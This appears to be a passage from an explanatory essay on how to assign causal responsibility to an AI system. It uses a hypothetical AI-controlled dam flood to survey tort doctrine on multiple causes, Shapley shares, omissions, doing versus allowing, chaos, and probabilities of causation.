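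The railway had relied on an 1898 Wisconsin decision, which Occidental College's *Case brief* reproduces in part. In that case, a fire from the same railway company's land had joined a fire of unknown origin and burned down a lumber camp that either fire alone would have destroyed. The Wisconsin court held that the railway was not liable. Lees refused to follow this rule. If fires from two railway companies merged, both companies would be liable, but under the Wisconsin rule nobody would be liable if one of the fires was of unknown origin. A Minnesota statute made railways liable for fires from their engines without proof of negligence, and Lees thought the result would have been the same without it. He also doubted that the evidence raised the issue of merged fires, so the judgment is a weaker precedent on that issue than its fame suggests.

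The Wisconsin court narrowed its own rule in *Kingston v. Chicago & Nw. Ry. Co* (Owen, 1927). Two fires of about equal size had joined 940 feet north of the plaintiff's property, and either alone would have destroyed it. Sparks from the railway's engine had started one, and the other's origin was unknown. The second fire was small and only a day old, and nothing in the record suggested a natural origin, so Owen considered it "morally certain" that a person had set it. He held the railway liable for the whole loss because, if two wrongdoers could each use the other's fire as a defence, both would escape liability and the victim would bear the loss.

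Owen then suggested that the railway might have escaped liability if the other fire had come from a natural cause such as lightning, or if a forest fire had overwhelmed its own, much smaller fire. The railway would have had to prove either one. These remarks weren't needed to decide the case, so they don't bind later courts, and most courts have held defendants liable even when the other cause was natural.

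### Does it matter that the other cause was natural?

Suppose the system's release adds 2.5 m of water in the town, and another source adds 2.5 m at the same moment. On Owen's suggestion, the system's owner is liable if the other source was a second, badly run dam, but not if it was a storm. Von Wright made the same distinction between a second gunman and a stroke, and that distinction needed a further reason to support it.

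One reason to treat the two cases differently is that damages are supposed to put victims where they would have been if nobody had wronged them. In the case with two dams, the streets would have been dry if both had been operated properly. When only the system is at fault, the storm would have flooded the streets anyway, so paying for the flood leaves the townspeople better off than they would have been without the wrong. Kohn (2022), in *COVID-19 and the Problem of Multiple Sufficient Causes*, reports that people who want to limit liability in such cases make this argument.

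She opposes the limit, partly because blameless people can also be "innocent" causes. In her example, a nursing home carelessly leaves its staff without protective equipment, and they expose a bed-bound woman to COVID-19. Another resident, who has a brain injury and can't understand the danger, exposes her at the same time, and the woman dies. If an innocent second cause is a defence, the home can escape liability by pointing to the other resident.

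An AI system could have the same effect. If the system opened its gate through nobody's fault while the operator of the second dam was careless, that operator could blame the system's release and pay nothing. The argument from compensation also doesn't answer the causal question. The water from the system's gate did the same thing in the streets whether it met storm water or another dam's release, so any reason for treating the storm differently concerns payment.

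The American Law Institute, an organisation of lawyers, judges and academics, publishes influential summaries of the common law called Restatements. Under section 27 of its Third Restatement of Torts, each act counts as a factual cause if it alone would have caused the same harm at the same time. Sebok (2024), in *Damages*, explains that this applies even if the other cause was innocent, but that the section leaves the amount of damages open. He then sets out the rules in a draft of a later part of the Restatement, on remedies:

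| Other cause, enough for the same harm | At the same time | Later, but before the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Another wrong | Both wrongdoers can be liable | The first wrongdoer pays for the whole loss |
| An innocent event | No position | The first wrongdoer pays only for the loss up to that event |

The draft takes no position on simultaneous innocent causes because two principles conflict. Wrongdoers should repair the harm that results from their wrongs, but they should not have to pay for harm that nature would have caused anyway.

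Sebok also doubts the draft's rules for later causes. Suppose a careless cyclist ends the career of a basketball player who has five years left on a contract worth a million dollars a year. A year later, just before the trial, a second event would have ended it anyway. If that event was a doctor's malpractice, the cyclist owes $5 million, but if it was a disease, he owes $1 million. Sebok sees no reason for the difference, and he isn't sure that a natural cause should reduce damages at all. If a careless injury leaves a woman unable to have children, he thinks she should be compensated for a lifetime of that loss, even if a disease would have done the same a year later. He admits he has no conclusive argument for this.

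Sebok was discussing a draft, so the final rules may differ. The American Law Institute's project page *Torts* (2019, since updated) shows that members approved further material on compensatory damages in 2024.

In the preemption case, the release flooded the town at noon, and the storm crest would have flooded it at six. If courts applied the draft's rule, the system's owner might have to pay for only six hours of flooding. If the later water came from a carelessly run dam instead, the release would still be the cause of the noon flood, but the owner would have to pay for the full damage.

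### Dividing a flood into shares

In the lumber camp case, the jury tried to split the loss evenly, although nobody had measured how much of it the railway had caused. It made the railway pay for half, about $26,000 after insurance. The trial judge then ordered the railway to pay for everything, nearly $56,000 before insurance, and the supreme court reversed his judgment.

The same problem arises in the basic dam case. The river stands at 3.0 m with neither the storm nor the release, at 4.0 m with only the release, at 4.5 m with only the storm, and at 5.5 m with both. Suppose the flood does $10 million of damage. By the but-for test, the storm and the release each account for all of it, so their effects add up to $20 million.

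Percentages can describe each cause's share of the damage when the effects add up. If the release had ruined one street and the storm another, we could measure the damage from each. In the basic case, the two interact and neither does any damage alone, so there are no separate shares to measure.

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to share out a joint result in 1953. His method adds the contributors one at a time, records how much each adds to the result, and averages over every possible order. With two contributors, if *v* is the damage done by a given combination, then:

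release's share = ½ × [*v*(release) − *v*(neither)] + ½ × [*v*(both) − *v*(storm)]

In the basic case, the release's share is ½ × (0 − 0) + ½ × (10 − 0), or $5 million, and the storm gets the other $5 million. If the storm and the release are each enough to cause the same $10 million of damage, the release's share is ½ × (10 − 0) + ½ × (10 − 10), which is also $5 million. So the Shapley value gives the release the same share whether the town would have avoided the damage without it or suffered the same damage anyway.

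The Shapley value is more informative when each cause does some of the harm alone. If the storm and the release each add 2.5 m, the water in the town is 3.0 m deep. Either alone would have flooded the town to a depth of 0.5 m, and the remaining 2.0 m required both. The Shapley value gives each cause its own 0.5 m plus half of the 2.0 m.

That equal division of the joint part is an assumption. The Shapley value is the only rule that meets Shapley's four conditions: the shares add up to the total, contributors with interchangeable effects get equal shares, a contributor that never makes a difference gets nothing, and a contributor's shares of two separate losses add up to its share of the combined loss. But an investigator might reject the equal treatment, for example because the storm came first and the system opened the gate knowing that the river was already high. If only the actual order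 counted, the release's share would be the whole $10 million.

The shares also depend on how the analyst counts causes. Suppose the storm's water came down two tributaries, half in each. If the analyst treats the tributaries as separate causes, each adds 0.75 m, and the town floods only if both tributaries and the release contribute. The release's share then falls from a half to a third, although the same water reached the town.

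Even an agreed split wouldn't show who should pay. Unless the system's owner paid for everything, the townspeople would have to bear the storm's half of the cost. Courts usually hold each wrongdoer liable for the whole loss in such cases. When they divide damages between several wrongdoers, they can consider how strongly each one's act contributed, but they also consider fault. An accident investigator can leave that division to the courts and report the four river levels, which show what the storm and the release would each have done alone and what they did together.

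## Is letting a natural harm happen something the AI system did?

Suppose the storm alone adds 2.5 m, so the river rises from 3.0 m to 5.5 m and floods the town. The system could have held back 1.0 m by shutting a gate, which would have kept the peak at 4.5 m, but it sends no command. A side-effect penalty that uses inaction as its baseline would be zero for this flood. But the omission is a cause under the but-for test, because the town would have stayed dry if the system had shut the gate. The test also counts as causes the omissions of the operator, who could have shut the gate by hand, and of a passing cyclist, who could have climbed the fence and pulled the lever. Von Wright's notion of forbearance doesn't exclude the cyclist either, since it means not doing what one is able to do.

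### All omissions, or none

McGrath (2002), in *Causation in Metaphysics and Moral Theory*, presents a dilemma about whether omissions are causes. Barry promises to water Alice's plant but doesn't, and it dies. Carlos, who lives in Australia and has never heard of Alice, didn't water it either. Most people would say that Barry's omission caused the death and Carlos's didn't. Yet the plant would have lived if either man had watered it, and it is hard to see how a promise could make a causal difference. So it seems that either omissions never cause anything or they cause far more than people think.

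David Lewis was willing to accept the second option. He held that omissions like Carlos's are causes, but that we seldom have reason to mention them. McGrath replies that people do more than fail to mention Carlos. If asked, Alice would deny that he caused the death, and telling her that he could have prevented it wouldn't obviously change her mind.

Beebee (2004), in *Causing and Nothingness*, takes the first option. She holds that causation relates events, and a failure to water a plant is not an event. But an omission can still help explain an event, because an explanation can describe what the event's causal history lacked. On this view, the storm caused the flood and the system's inaction did not, though it is true that the town flooded *because* the system left the gate open. It is equally true that the town flooded because the cyclist didn't stop, but that explanation is useless to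 somebody who wants to know whom to blame. It would be similarly useless for Beebee to say that she attended a seminar because no polar bear attacked her.

Beebee claims only that her account is no less plausible than one on which absences are causes. *Error Theories of Absence Causation Are Not (Yet) Adequately Motivated* rejects several arguments for views like hers, including the argument that they require fewer kinds of things to exist. Machines raise a further difficulty for such views. Suppose an electromagnet holds the dam's gate shut, and the system opens the gate by cutting the current. The system's command plainly causes the gate to open, but it does so through an absence of current, which is hard to explain if absences cause nothing.

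### What was supposed to happen

A middle position would count the controller's omission as a cause but not the cyclist's. Hart and Honoré proposed that an omission counts as a cause if it is abnormal, as when someone who usually waters her neighbour's orchids stops. Beebee reports two counterexamples from the legal scholar Jane Stapleton. If a man ignores his dog's eye disease and the dog goes blind, people call his neglect a cause even if he always neglects the dog. If a park ranger fails to inspect a rotten tree and it crushes some rare flowers, her omission counts even on her first day, because she had a legal duty to inspect the tree.

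Beebee also considers a version without duties, on which an omission is a cause only if the omitted act happens in some possible world reasonably close to ours. On this version, a drug company could be so negligent that a world in which it tested its drugs properly would be too remote, and its failure to test them would then have no effects. Any cutoff for how close a world must be would also be arbitrary.

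McGrath rejects two further proposals:

- **The agent morally ought to have acted.** An alarm clock that doesn't ring makes its owner late, but clocks have no moral duties.
- **It was reasonable to expect the act.** Larry promises to water plants because he enjoys seeing them die, and he plants evidence that innocent Iris will water this one. It is then reasonable to expect Iris to do it, but Larry's omission caused the death.

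On her own proposal, an omission causes an event if the missing act would have prevented the event and preventing it would have been normal by some standard that applies. The omission also causes whatever that event causes. "Normal" means what is supposed to happen, which may be rare. Tadpoles are supposed to become frogs, though most get eaten first. The standard can come from a promise, a design, biology or just a habit. If a man hikes into a forest every week to water a wild plant and then forgets, his omission is a cause of its death.

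In each row below, the same storm floods the town and the controller does nothing.

| Controller | But-for test | Reasonably close world | McGrath's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built to shut the gate in storms, and usually does | Cause | Cause | Cause |
| Built to shut the gate in storms, but never has | Cause | Probably not | Cause |
| Built only to generate power, but has shut the gate in every past storm | Cause | Cause | Cause |
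| Built only to generate power, and has never shut the gate in a storm | Cause | Probably not | Not a cause |

McGrath's verdicts are the most sensible, but they make causation depend partly on norms. Beebee objects that no philosopher in her tradition accepts this, and that people with different standards would then disagree about what caused what. McGrath accepts that causation by omission is partly normative, but replies that some standards are not human ones. Rain, for example, can fail to arrive in its usual season. *Absence and Abnormality* objects that such accounts give wrong answers about mechanisms that work by double prevention, where one thing stops another from preventing an outcome. The magnetic gate works this way. During a scheduled release the current is supposed to be off, yet its absence still seems to be a cause of the gate's opening.

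The reasoning can also become circular. If an investigator needs to know the controller's duty before she can say that the controller caused the flood, she can't then cite the causal finding as independent evidence that it failed in that duty. The law could avoid this by making people answerable for some omissions without calling those omissions causes. Stark (2025), in *Omissions, Non-Interventions and Causation*, argues that the legal theorist Andrew Simester needs to explain more fully why the law should recognise omissions as causes instead of treating them as a separate ground of responsibility.

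### Two buttons

Sartorio (2004), in *How to Be Responsible for Something Without Causing It*, accepts that omissions can be causes but argues that responsibility doesn't always depend on this. In her example, a chemical leak will cause an explosion unless two buttons in separate rooms are down at the same moment. Two workers, who can't contact each other, each decide to go on reading a magazine. In a second version, a machine is supposed to press the other button, but the button sticks. Her argument has three premises:

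1. In the first version, each worker is responsible for the explosion. Otherwise their two wrongs would cancel out, a result that Owen also refused to accept for the merged fires.
2. In the second version, the worker's omission didn't cause the explosion, because pressing one button would have achieved nothing. If it were a cause anyway, then someone who didn't try to rescue a drowning child would have caused the death even if sharks would have stopped him. Sartorio argues that almost any omission would then cause almost anything that followed it.
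3. The worker's omission has the same causal role in both versions. If two rocks hit a window, whether a person or a catapult threw the second makes no difference to what the first one caused.

So in the first version, each worker is responsible for an explosion that his own omission didn't cause. According to Sartorio, the workers' joint failure to press both buttons caused the explosion, and each worker is responsible for that failure. On her view, a person is responsible for an outcome only if they are responsible for one of its causes, but that cause need not be their own act or omission.

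The second premise is the most open to dispute. Wright's test counts each omission as a cause, since either unpressed button was enough for the explosion. Anyone who prefers that test must accept the same result for the child and the sharks. Halpern's 2015 definition is closer to Sartorio's view, since it counts the two omissions together as the cause, but neither one alone.

Suppose the dam has two gates that can each hold back 0.4 m, one run by the system and one by the operator. The river peaks at 5.1 m with one gate shut and 4.7 m with both shut, so only shutting both saves the town. Both stay open, and the town floods. Whether Sartorio would hold the operator responsible for the flood depends on whether the system is more like the other worker or the stuck button. If it is like the stuck button, the operator is responsible only for not trying. In that case, perhaps nobody is responsible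 for the flood, unless the people who built or ran the system take the place of the other worker.

### Doing harm and allowing it

If omissions can be causes, calling a system a cause doesn't tell us whether it released water or failed to hold it back. Moral philosophers distinguish the two as doing harm and allowing it. Woollard (2024), in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing*, considers this distinction central to how we understand our own agency and its relation to other causal processes.

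Many philosophers believe that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* reports Warren Quinn's explanation that overriding a person's right not to be harmed takes a stronger justification than overriding their right to be helped. But when neither is justified, allowing harm can be as bad as doing it. Similarly, a police search of a home is easier to justify than a search by a neighbour, but an unjustified police search is no less wrong.

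The line between doing harm and allowing it is difficult to draw. Quinn's account relies on the difference between action and inaction, but the two distinctions don't always seem to match. An actor can spoil a performance by not turning up, and a donor can let a child starve by phoning to cancel a payment. In software, the difference between action and inaction may be trivial. One controller might leave a gate open by sending nothing, while another does so by sending "stay open" every second.

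Another suggestion is that an agent merely allows a harm if the harm would have happened had the agent never existed. Shelly Kagan gives the counterexample of a king who refuses to feed his younger brother. The king only lets his brother starve, yet if the king had never been born, the brother would have inherited the throne and eaten well. The test likewise implies that the silent controller did the flooding if the dam's owner would otherwise have employed an operator who shut the gate.

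Under Jonathan Bennett's test, an agent did a harm if most of the ways it could have moved would have avoided the harm, and allowed it if most would have led to it. If a controller can only send "open" or "shut", and one command leads to the harm while the other avoids it, neither outcome has a majority. If the controller has a thousand settings, the answer depends on how the engineers divided its range into settings.

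Philippa Foot focuses on the sequence of events that leads to the harm. According to McGrath, Foot recognised two kinds of allowing. One is failing to stop a sequence that is already under way, which fits the controller that ignores a storm. The other is removing an obstacle that holds a sequence back, like pulling a plug and letting the water flow. But a dam's gate is also an obstacle, so by this definition the system that opened the gate in the original story only allowed the town to flood. McGrath's counterexample is a man who blows up a dam and drowns the villagers below, which is surely more than letting them drown.

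Woollard's theory starts from Foot's and uses the notion of "normal presuppositions". A review of her book, *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm (2015)*, argues that this notion seems to leave her unable to account for some clear cases of doing harm.

### Switching off the pump

Removing a barrier is the hardest case. Suppose the storm again adds 2.5 m, but a pump is keeping the river 1.0 m lower, at 4.5 m, by moving water into a quarry. The system switches off the pump, the river rises to 5.5 m, and the town floods. The system added no water, but it did more than fail to prevent the flood.

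McMahan (1993), in *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid*, proposes that such cases depend on who provided the protection and whether it needs continuing effort. A Dutch boy has his finger in a leaking dike. If he gets tired and takes it out, he lets the villagers die. If his father pulls him away because he is late for dinner, the father kills them. It is different if the protection is complete and sustains itself, because removing it then generally counts as killing. At the dam, the test would work roughly like this:

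| What the system does | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Stops a pump that it started and must keep running | Lets the town flood |
| Stops a pump that the town's crew started and must keep running | Floods the town |
| Opens a finished floodwall that needs no further effort | Floods the town |

McMahan was looking for "empirical criteria", and who started a pump is an empirical question. But the pump may belong to the town and run on the town's electricity, while the system only decides when it runs. If the system is the owner's tool, the owner is withdrawing her own help when the system stops the pump, but if the system is a separate agent, it may be withdrawing someone else's help.

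Asking whether the protection needs continuing effort is no clearer a test. Once started, one pump might need only power to keep running until the program sends "stop", while another also needs the program to renew its command every minute. The river would rise by the same amount if either pump stopped, so how the pumps are wired is a weak reason to say that the system flooded the town in one case and let it flood in the other.

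Whether people were entitled to rely on the system's help also seems to matter. Suppose the owner promised that the system would run the pump all night, so the townspeople put away their sandbags. If the system then stops the pump at midnight, it seems to have done more than withdraw its own help. McGrath compares a doctor who switches off a life-support machine at the patient's request with an enemy who creeps in and switches off the same machine. People tend to say that the doctor lets the patient die and the enemy kills him. McGrath finds no causal difference between the two cases, and thinks the moral difference is that the doctor had permission.

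### Can the distinction be purely causal?

McGrath defines making and allowing in almost purely causal terms. An agent *makes* something happen if an unbroken chain of causes connects what the agent did to the outcome. An agent *allows* something to happen if the agent causes it by an omission or by removing something that would have prevented it. The categories can overlap. For example, a man who drowns villagers by blowing up a dam both makes them drown and allows them to drown.

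Opening the gate in the original story is likewise both a making and an allowing, and so, presumably, is switching off the pump. Ignoring the storm is only an allowing, because nothing connects an omission to the flood in this way. An investigator can therefore distinguish opening the gate from ignoring the storm by checking whether a command changed the flow, without considering anyone's duties. However, this puts a system that stops its own voluntary pumping in the same category as one that sabotages the town's pump. McGrath accepts such results and argues that the difference between making and allowing does not itself matter morally.

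The definition still relies on a standard in one place. For McGrath, the silent controller allowed the flood only if its omission caused the flood, and her account of causation by omission depends on what was supposed to happen. Without this causal requirement, anyone who was able to prevent the flood would count as allowing it, which would include the cyclist again. None of the non-normative tests described here reliably picks out the controller alone.

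An investigator who blames an AI system's inaction for a flood should name the standard she is using, such as the design specification, the operating manual or the system's past practice. This matters most for systems with wide powers. A program that can only move one gate can fail to prevent only a few things, but a language model that can also send messages and write code could have prevented many. The standards may also conflict. If the manual says to leave the gate open in storms but the system has always shut it, on McGrath's account the past practice alone is enough to make leaving the gate open a cause of the flood.

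## How much of an outcome is the AI system's doing when chance is involved?

An investigator calculates that the river would have peaked at 4.5 m without the release by keeping the storm as it was and removing only the water from the gate. Assuming the same storm is safe when it is already overhead, but less safe for a storm ten years later, because the release may have changed the weather by then.

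In *Predictability* (1972), the meteorologist Edward Lorenz asked whether the flap of a butterfly's wings in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas. He compared pairs of computer simulations that started from slightly different weather. Small differences in the broad pattern doubled in about three days, while differences in fine detail, such as the positions of individual clouds, did so within hours or less. Doubling every three days multiplies a difference by about a thousand in a month, though the growth slows as the difference gets larger.

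Lorenz left the question about the butterfly open. Pielke, Shen and Zeng (2024), in *Butterfly effects*, answer no, because a disturbance that small dissipates at the scale of molecules before it can spread. Their argument doesn't apply to the dam, since a flooded valley is far larger than a butterfly and water evaporating from it changes the air above.

If the atmosphere is as unstable as Lorenz believed, a strict but-for test makes the release a cause of storms for years afterwards, since without it they would have come at other times and places. The test also makes the release a cause of good weather wherever a storm would otherwise have struck. Lorenz pointed out that if a butterfly's flap can start a tornado, it can equally well prevent one, and that millions of other butterflies are flapping too. Nobody can work out which storms the release caused and which it prevented, because nobody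 can observe the weather that would have occurred without it, and a forecast of that weather would soon go wrong.

### The bandit's mercy

In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman made a similar argument about human affairs. In Shiller's retelling in *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects*, a bandit called Richard raids a village in what is now southern Germany around 100 BC. On a whim he spares a pregnant woman, Angie, who is an ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Had Richard killed her, Hitler would never have existed, so the harm to Hitler's victims is also a result of Richard's mercy.

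According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"*, acts that affect who will be born normally have effects that spread without limit and that no one can trace. Many important acts are of this kind, and a very large number of trivial ones lead to others that are. The consequences anyone can foresee are therefore "a drop in the ocean". Lenman was arguing against consequentialism, the view that an act's consequences alone make it right or wrong, but his argument also creates a problem for the but-for test. If a flooded road delays hundreds of people on their way home, some of them conceive different children as a result, and the test counts the dam's controller as a cause of whatever those children do.

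Shiller replies that we should compare probabilities. If the world contains genuine chance, an act leaves many futures open, and its effect is how much it changes the probability of each kind of future. He measures this by adding up the sizes of the changes in the probabilities of the possible results and halving the total. A coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time differs from a fair coin by 0.1 on this measure.

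He uses two coins to illustrate how such differences fade. One lands heads 98 per cent of the time, and the other lands tails 98 per cent of the time. Somebody tosses one of them repeatedly, switching coins whenever the one in use lands against its bias. The choice of the first coin almost settles the first toss. By the hundredth toss, the chance of heads is about 51 per cent if the heads coin went first and about 49 per cent if the tails coin did.

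Shiller thinks the distant effects of most ordinary acts fade in the same way. Hitler's existence depended on Richard's mercy, but that mercy may not have made a dictator like him any more likely. Lorenz similarly proposed that tiny disturbances may change the order in which tornadoes occur but not how often. On this view, the release made a flood at noon more likely but did not change the chance of a bad storm ten years later.

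The reply is weaker if the atmosphere is chaotic but deterministic. There is then one future with the release and one without it, and a hurricane may occur in only one of them. Shiller accepts that without genuine chance no act has chancy consequences in his sense. Hajek, in *Consequentialism Cluelessness Clumsiness and Counterfactuals*, is more sceptical that there is a single alternative future. He calls the foundations of a theory that relies on an act's actual consequences "highly dubious", and considers using objective probabilities or probabilities based on evidence instead. An investigator can use evidence-based probabilities even in a deterministic world, since she has to estimate them from rainfall records either way.

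### Sixty floods in a hundred storms

Comparing probabilities shows what a release tends to do, but not whether a particular release changed the outcome on a particular night. For that, Judea Pearl defined three further probabilities in 1999, which *Answering Causal Queries at Layer 3 with DiscoSCMs* (2023) sets out. Suppose the town floods with probability 0.6 if the gate opens in a storm and 0.2 if it stays shut.

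| Probability of | Meaning at the dam | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | The town would have stayed dry with the gate shut, given that the gate opened and the town flooded | (0.6 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 0.67 |
| Sufficiency | The town would have flooded with the gate open, given that the gate stayed shut and the town stayed dry | (0.6 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2) = 0.5 |
| Necessity and sufficiency | The town would flood with the gate open and stay dry with it shut | 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 |

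Both values follow from counting outcomes in 100 hypothetical storms. Opening the gate in all of them would flood the town 60 times, and keeping it shut would flood the town 20 times. If a release never prevents a flood, those 20 storms are among the 60. So 20 storms flood the town either way, 40 flood it only if the gate opens, and 40 don't flood it at all. Of the 60 floods with the gate open, 40 would not have happened with it shut, which gives 0.67. Of the 80 storms that leave the town dry with the gate shut, 40 would have flooded it had the gate opened, which gives 0.5.

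This calculation needs two assumptions. One is that nothing confounds the comparison. If the system opens the gate mainly in the worst storms, the records could show the same two figures even if opening it never made a difference.

The other assumption is that a release never prevents a flood. Statisticians call this monotonicity, and Kuroki (2012), in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*, calls it "no-prevention". It is doubtful at a dam, because an early release makes room in the reservoir and can prevent an overflow later. At the other extreme, a release might have prevented the flood in all 20 of the storms that flood the town with the gate shut. Then none of the 60 storms that flood the town with the gate open would have flooded it with the gate shut, so the probability of necessity would be 60/60, or 1.

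Without the second assumption, the same figures only place the probability of necessity between 0.67 and 1. Oddly, the more floods a release prevents in other storms, the more likely it is that this release caused this flood. Tian and Pearl (2000) prove in *Probabilities of Causation* that, in general, values calculated under monotonicity remain valid lower bounds without it.

A lower bound may be enough, because civil courts usually ask whether something is more likely than not, and 0.67 meets that standard. If the chance of a flood had been 0.3 with the release and 0.2 without it, the probability of necessity could be anything from 0.33 to 1, and the figures alone would not be enough to decide the case.

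More detailed records can narrow the range. Suppose half the storms are heavy and half are light. With the gate open, heavy storms always flood the town and light storms flood it 20 per cent of the time. With the gate shut, heavy storms flood it 40 per cent of the time and light storms never do. The average probability of a flood is still 0.6 with the gate open and 0.2 with it shut. But a release can't prevent a flood in either kind of storm, because heavy storms always flood the town when the gate is open and light storms never flood it when the gate is shut. The probability of necessity is therefore exactly 0.6 for a flood in a heavy storm and 1 for a flood in a light one. Kuroki derives narrower bounds from measurements of this kind, and *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) derives them from incomplete knowledge of what causes what.

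### Heatwaves with and without emissions

Climate scientists have the most developed practice of separating what people do from what nature would have done anyway. They can't rerun a summer without greenhouse gases, so they simulate the climate with human emissions and without them, and compare how often an extreme event occurs. If its probability is *p*₁ with emissions and *p*₀ without, the fraction of attributable risk is:

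fraction of attributable risk = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁

This is the same formula as for the probability of necessity, and it gives 0.67 for the release. In 2004, Peter Stott and colleagues studied the 2003 European heatwave this way.

Alexis Hannart and colleagues brought Pearl's distinction between necessity and sufficiency into this field in 2016. Stecher and Baumgärtner cite them for the view that the right measure may depend on the context. In an invented example, emissions raise the yearly chance of an extreme heatwave from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. The probability of necessity is then 0.9, but the probability of sufficiency is only 0.009. Emissions were very probably needed for the heatwave that occurred, but they would hardly ever have been enough to cause one in a year that would otherwise have had none. If emissions instead raise the chance of a milder hot spell from 50 to 90 per cent,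 the probability of necessity is 0.44 and the probability of sufficiency is 0.8. A court deciding who pays for a past disaster would care more about the probability of necessity, while a planner who wants to know what further emissions will bring would care more about the probability of sufficiency.

Risser, Ombadi and Wehner write in *Granger causal inference for climate change attribution* (2024) that event attribution estimates how much the likelihood or severity of a class of events has changed, not whether climate change "caused" a specific event. Simulations allow a clear causal claim because the researcher changes only the emissions, but the claim is only as good as the model. Long simulations on a coarse grid represent hurricanes, severe storms and some heatwaves poorly.

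For such events, researchers can use a detailed weather model to simulate the same storm with an estimate of the warming added or removed. This method, called a storyline approach, shows how much stronger the warming made the storm, but not how much more likely. Rerunning the dam's storm with the gate shut is the same kind of calculation. It puts the river 1.0 m lower but doesn't estimate how often such storms occur.

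Another group of methods needs no climate model. The economist Clive Granger proposed in 1969 that one thing causes another if its past values improve predictions of the other. An investigator could fit one equation that predicts the river from its own past and the rainfall, fit another that also includes the gate, and check whether the gate helps. This is quick and uses real observations, but it has several weaknesses:

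- If she leaves out the rainfall, the gate may seem to raise the river merely because both respond to storms.
- If both series rise over time, they will seem related whether or not they are. Risser and colleagues note that ice cream sales could "explain" a century of warming in this way.
- Daily records are too coarse for a small river, where rain can arrive downstream within hours.

Risser and colleagues recommend combining the two kinds of method and have more confidence in a conclusion that both support. The dam's investigator would have a stronger case if the flow model and the gauge records agreed.

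### How long an effect lasts

The probability of necessity treats the town as either flooded or dry. Stecher and Baumgärtner's measure also covers quantities, such as a river's level or the number of fish in it, that go on changing by themselves after somebody acts. They define an agent's causal responsibility for the state of such a system at a given time as:

R = [(P₁ − P₀) / P₁] × |*x*₁ − *x*₀| / max(*x*₁, *x*₀)

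Here *x*₁ is the actual state and *x*₀ is the state without the action. P₁ is the probability of a state close to the actual one with the action, and P₀ is that probability without it. If the action made that state no more likely, R is 0. The first factor is the fraction of attributable risk again. It is larger when the action raises a probability from 0.1 to 0.4 than from 0.6 to 0.9, because the first is a larger relative change. When nothing is uncertain, it equals 1.

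Whatever share the agent isn't responsible for is assigned to nature, so the two shares add up to 1, unlike Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility. But the agent's share depends on where the scale starts. The release raised the river from 4.5 m to 5.5 m, which gives a share of 1/5.5, or 0.18, measured from zero. The share is 1.0/2.5, or 0.4, if we measure from the river's ordinary level of 3.0 m, and 0.5/0.5, or 1, if we measure from the flood level of 5.0 m. An investigator who reports a share therefore has to say which quantity she divided. The share also shrinks as the system becomes more uncertain, so the same one-metre rise gives a smaller share on a more erratic river.

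The measure is most useful for following an effect over time. In one of their examples, a stock of 40 fish grows towards the 80 that its waters can support, at a rate of 0.05. If we treat each unit of time as a year, three different actions give these shares:

| Years after the action | Half the fish removed | Waters now support only 60 | Growth rate doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
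| 20 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| 50 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

Removing fish changes the system's state once. The stock then recovers towards the same 80 fish, so the agent's share shrinks to nothing. Damaging the habitat changes the system's dynamics, so the stock settles at 60 fish instead of 80, and the agent's share rises to a quarter and stays there. Doubling the growth rate also changes the dynamics, but it only affects how fast the stock reaches 80, so its effect fades too. Stecher and Baumgärtner suggest that society could choose a minimum share it considers significant. If the minimum were 0.1, an agent who removed half the fish would stop being responsible after about 57 years.

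A threshold can make a one-off change permanent. If the stock dies out whenever it falls below 30, cutting it from 40 to 20 eliminates it, and the agent's share rises towards 1 instead of falling. At the dam, the effect of one release soon fades if the river returns to its ordinary level within days, but it can last if the flood breaches a levee that nobody repairs or if the system adopts a new rule for every future storm.

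Stecher and Baumgärtner exclude chaotic systems, so these results don't show what happens to the weather. Two weather histories that start almost the same diverge, unlike two fish stocks, which converge from different starting points. Only the probabilities might converge, as Shiller argues, and to check that, an investigator has to look at many possible histories, not just one.

### The same luck with a different command

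Someone who bets on heads and sees the coin land tails will say that she would have won if she had bet on tails. She is imagining a different bet on the same toss. If she imagined a new toss as well, she could say only that she would have had an even chance of winning.

Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, apply this idea to simulated decision problems, in which an agent acts step by step and chance partly determines what follows. They tested it on simulated patients with sepsis, where a doctor might want to know which of them would have fared differently had an AI system chosen the treatment. They rewrite every chance event as a fixed rule with a hidden random input, so all the luck is in the inputs. The environment's reaction to a command, such as a gate that jams, works the same way. The counterfactual takes three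 steps:

1. Work out which hidden inputs could have produced what actually happened.
2. Change the action.
3. Run the rules again with the same inputs.

The difficulty is that different rules can produce the same probabilities. Oberst and Sontag give an example with four possible outcomes, which we can turn into four states of the town:

| | Bridge lost | Streets flooded | Only cellars flooded | Dry |
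|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate open | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Gate shut | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Suppose the gate opened and the streets flooded. One simulator draws a number between 0 and 1 and assigns each outcome a part of that range, in the order of the table. With the gate open, flooded streets occupy 0.25 to 0.5, so the number drawn must lie there. With the gate shut, a lost bridge has zero probability, so flooded streets occupy 0 to 0.25 and flooded cellars occupy 0.25 to 0.5. With the same number, only the cellars would have flooded.

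A second simulator puts "dry" before "only cellars flooded". With the gate shut, numbers from 0.25 to 0.75 now produce "dry", so the same luck would have left the town dry. Under either command, each outcome has the same probability in both simulators, so no amount of data about storms and gates could show which simulator is right.

Oberst and Sontag find the first answer unintuitive. Shutting the gate makes flooded cellars less likely and leaves flooded streets as likely as before, so it would be odd for shutting it to turn flooded streets into flooded cellars. They propose a condition called counterfactual stability, under which changing the action can replace the actual outcome only with one that has become more likely relative to it. With only two outcomes, this condition implies monotonicity.

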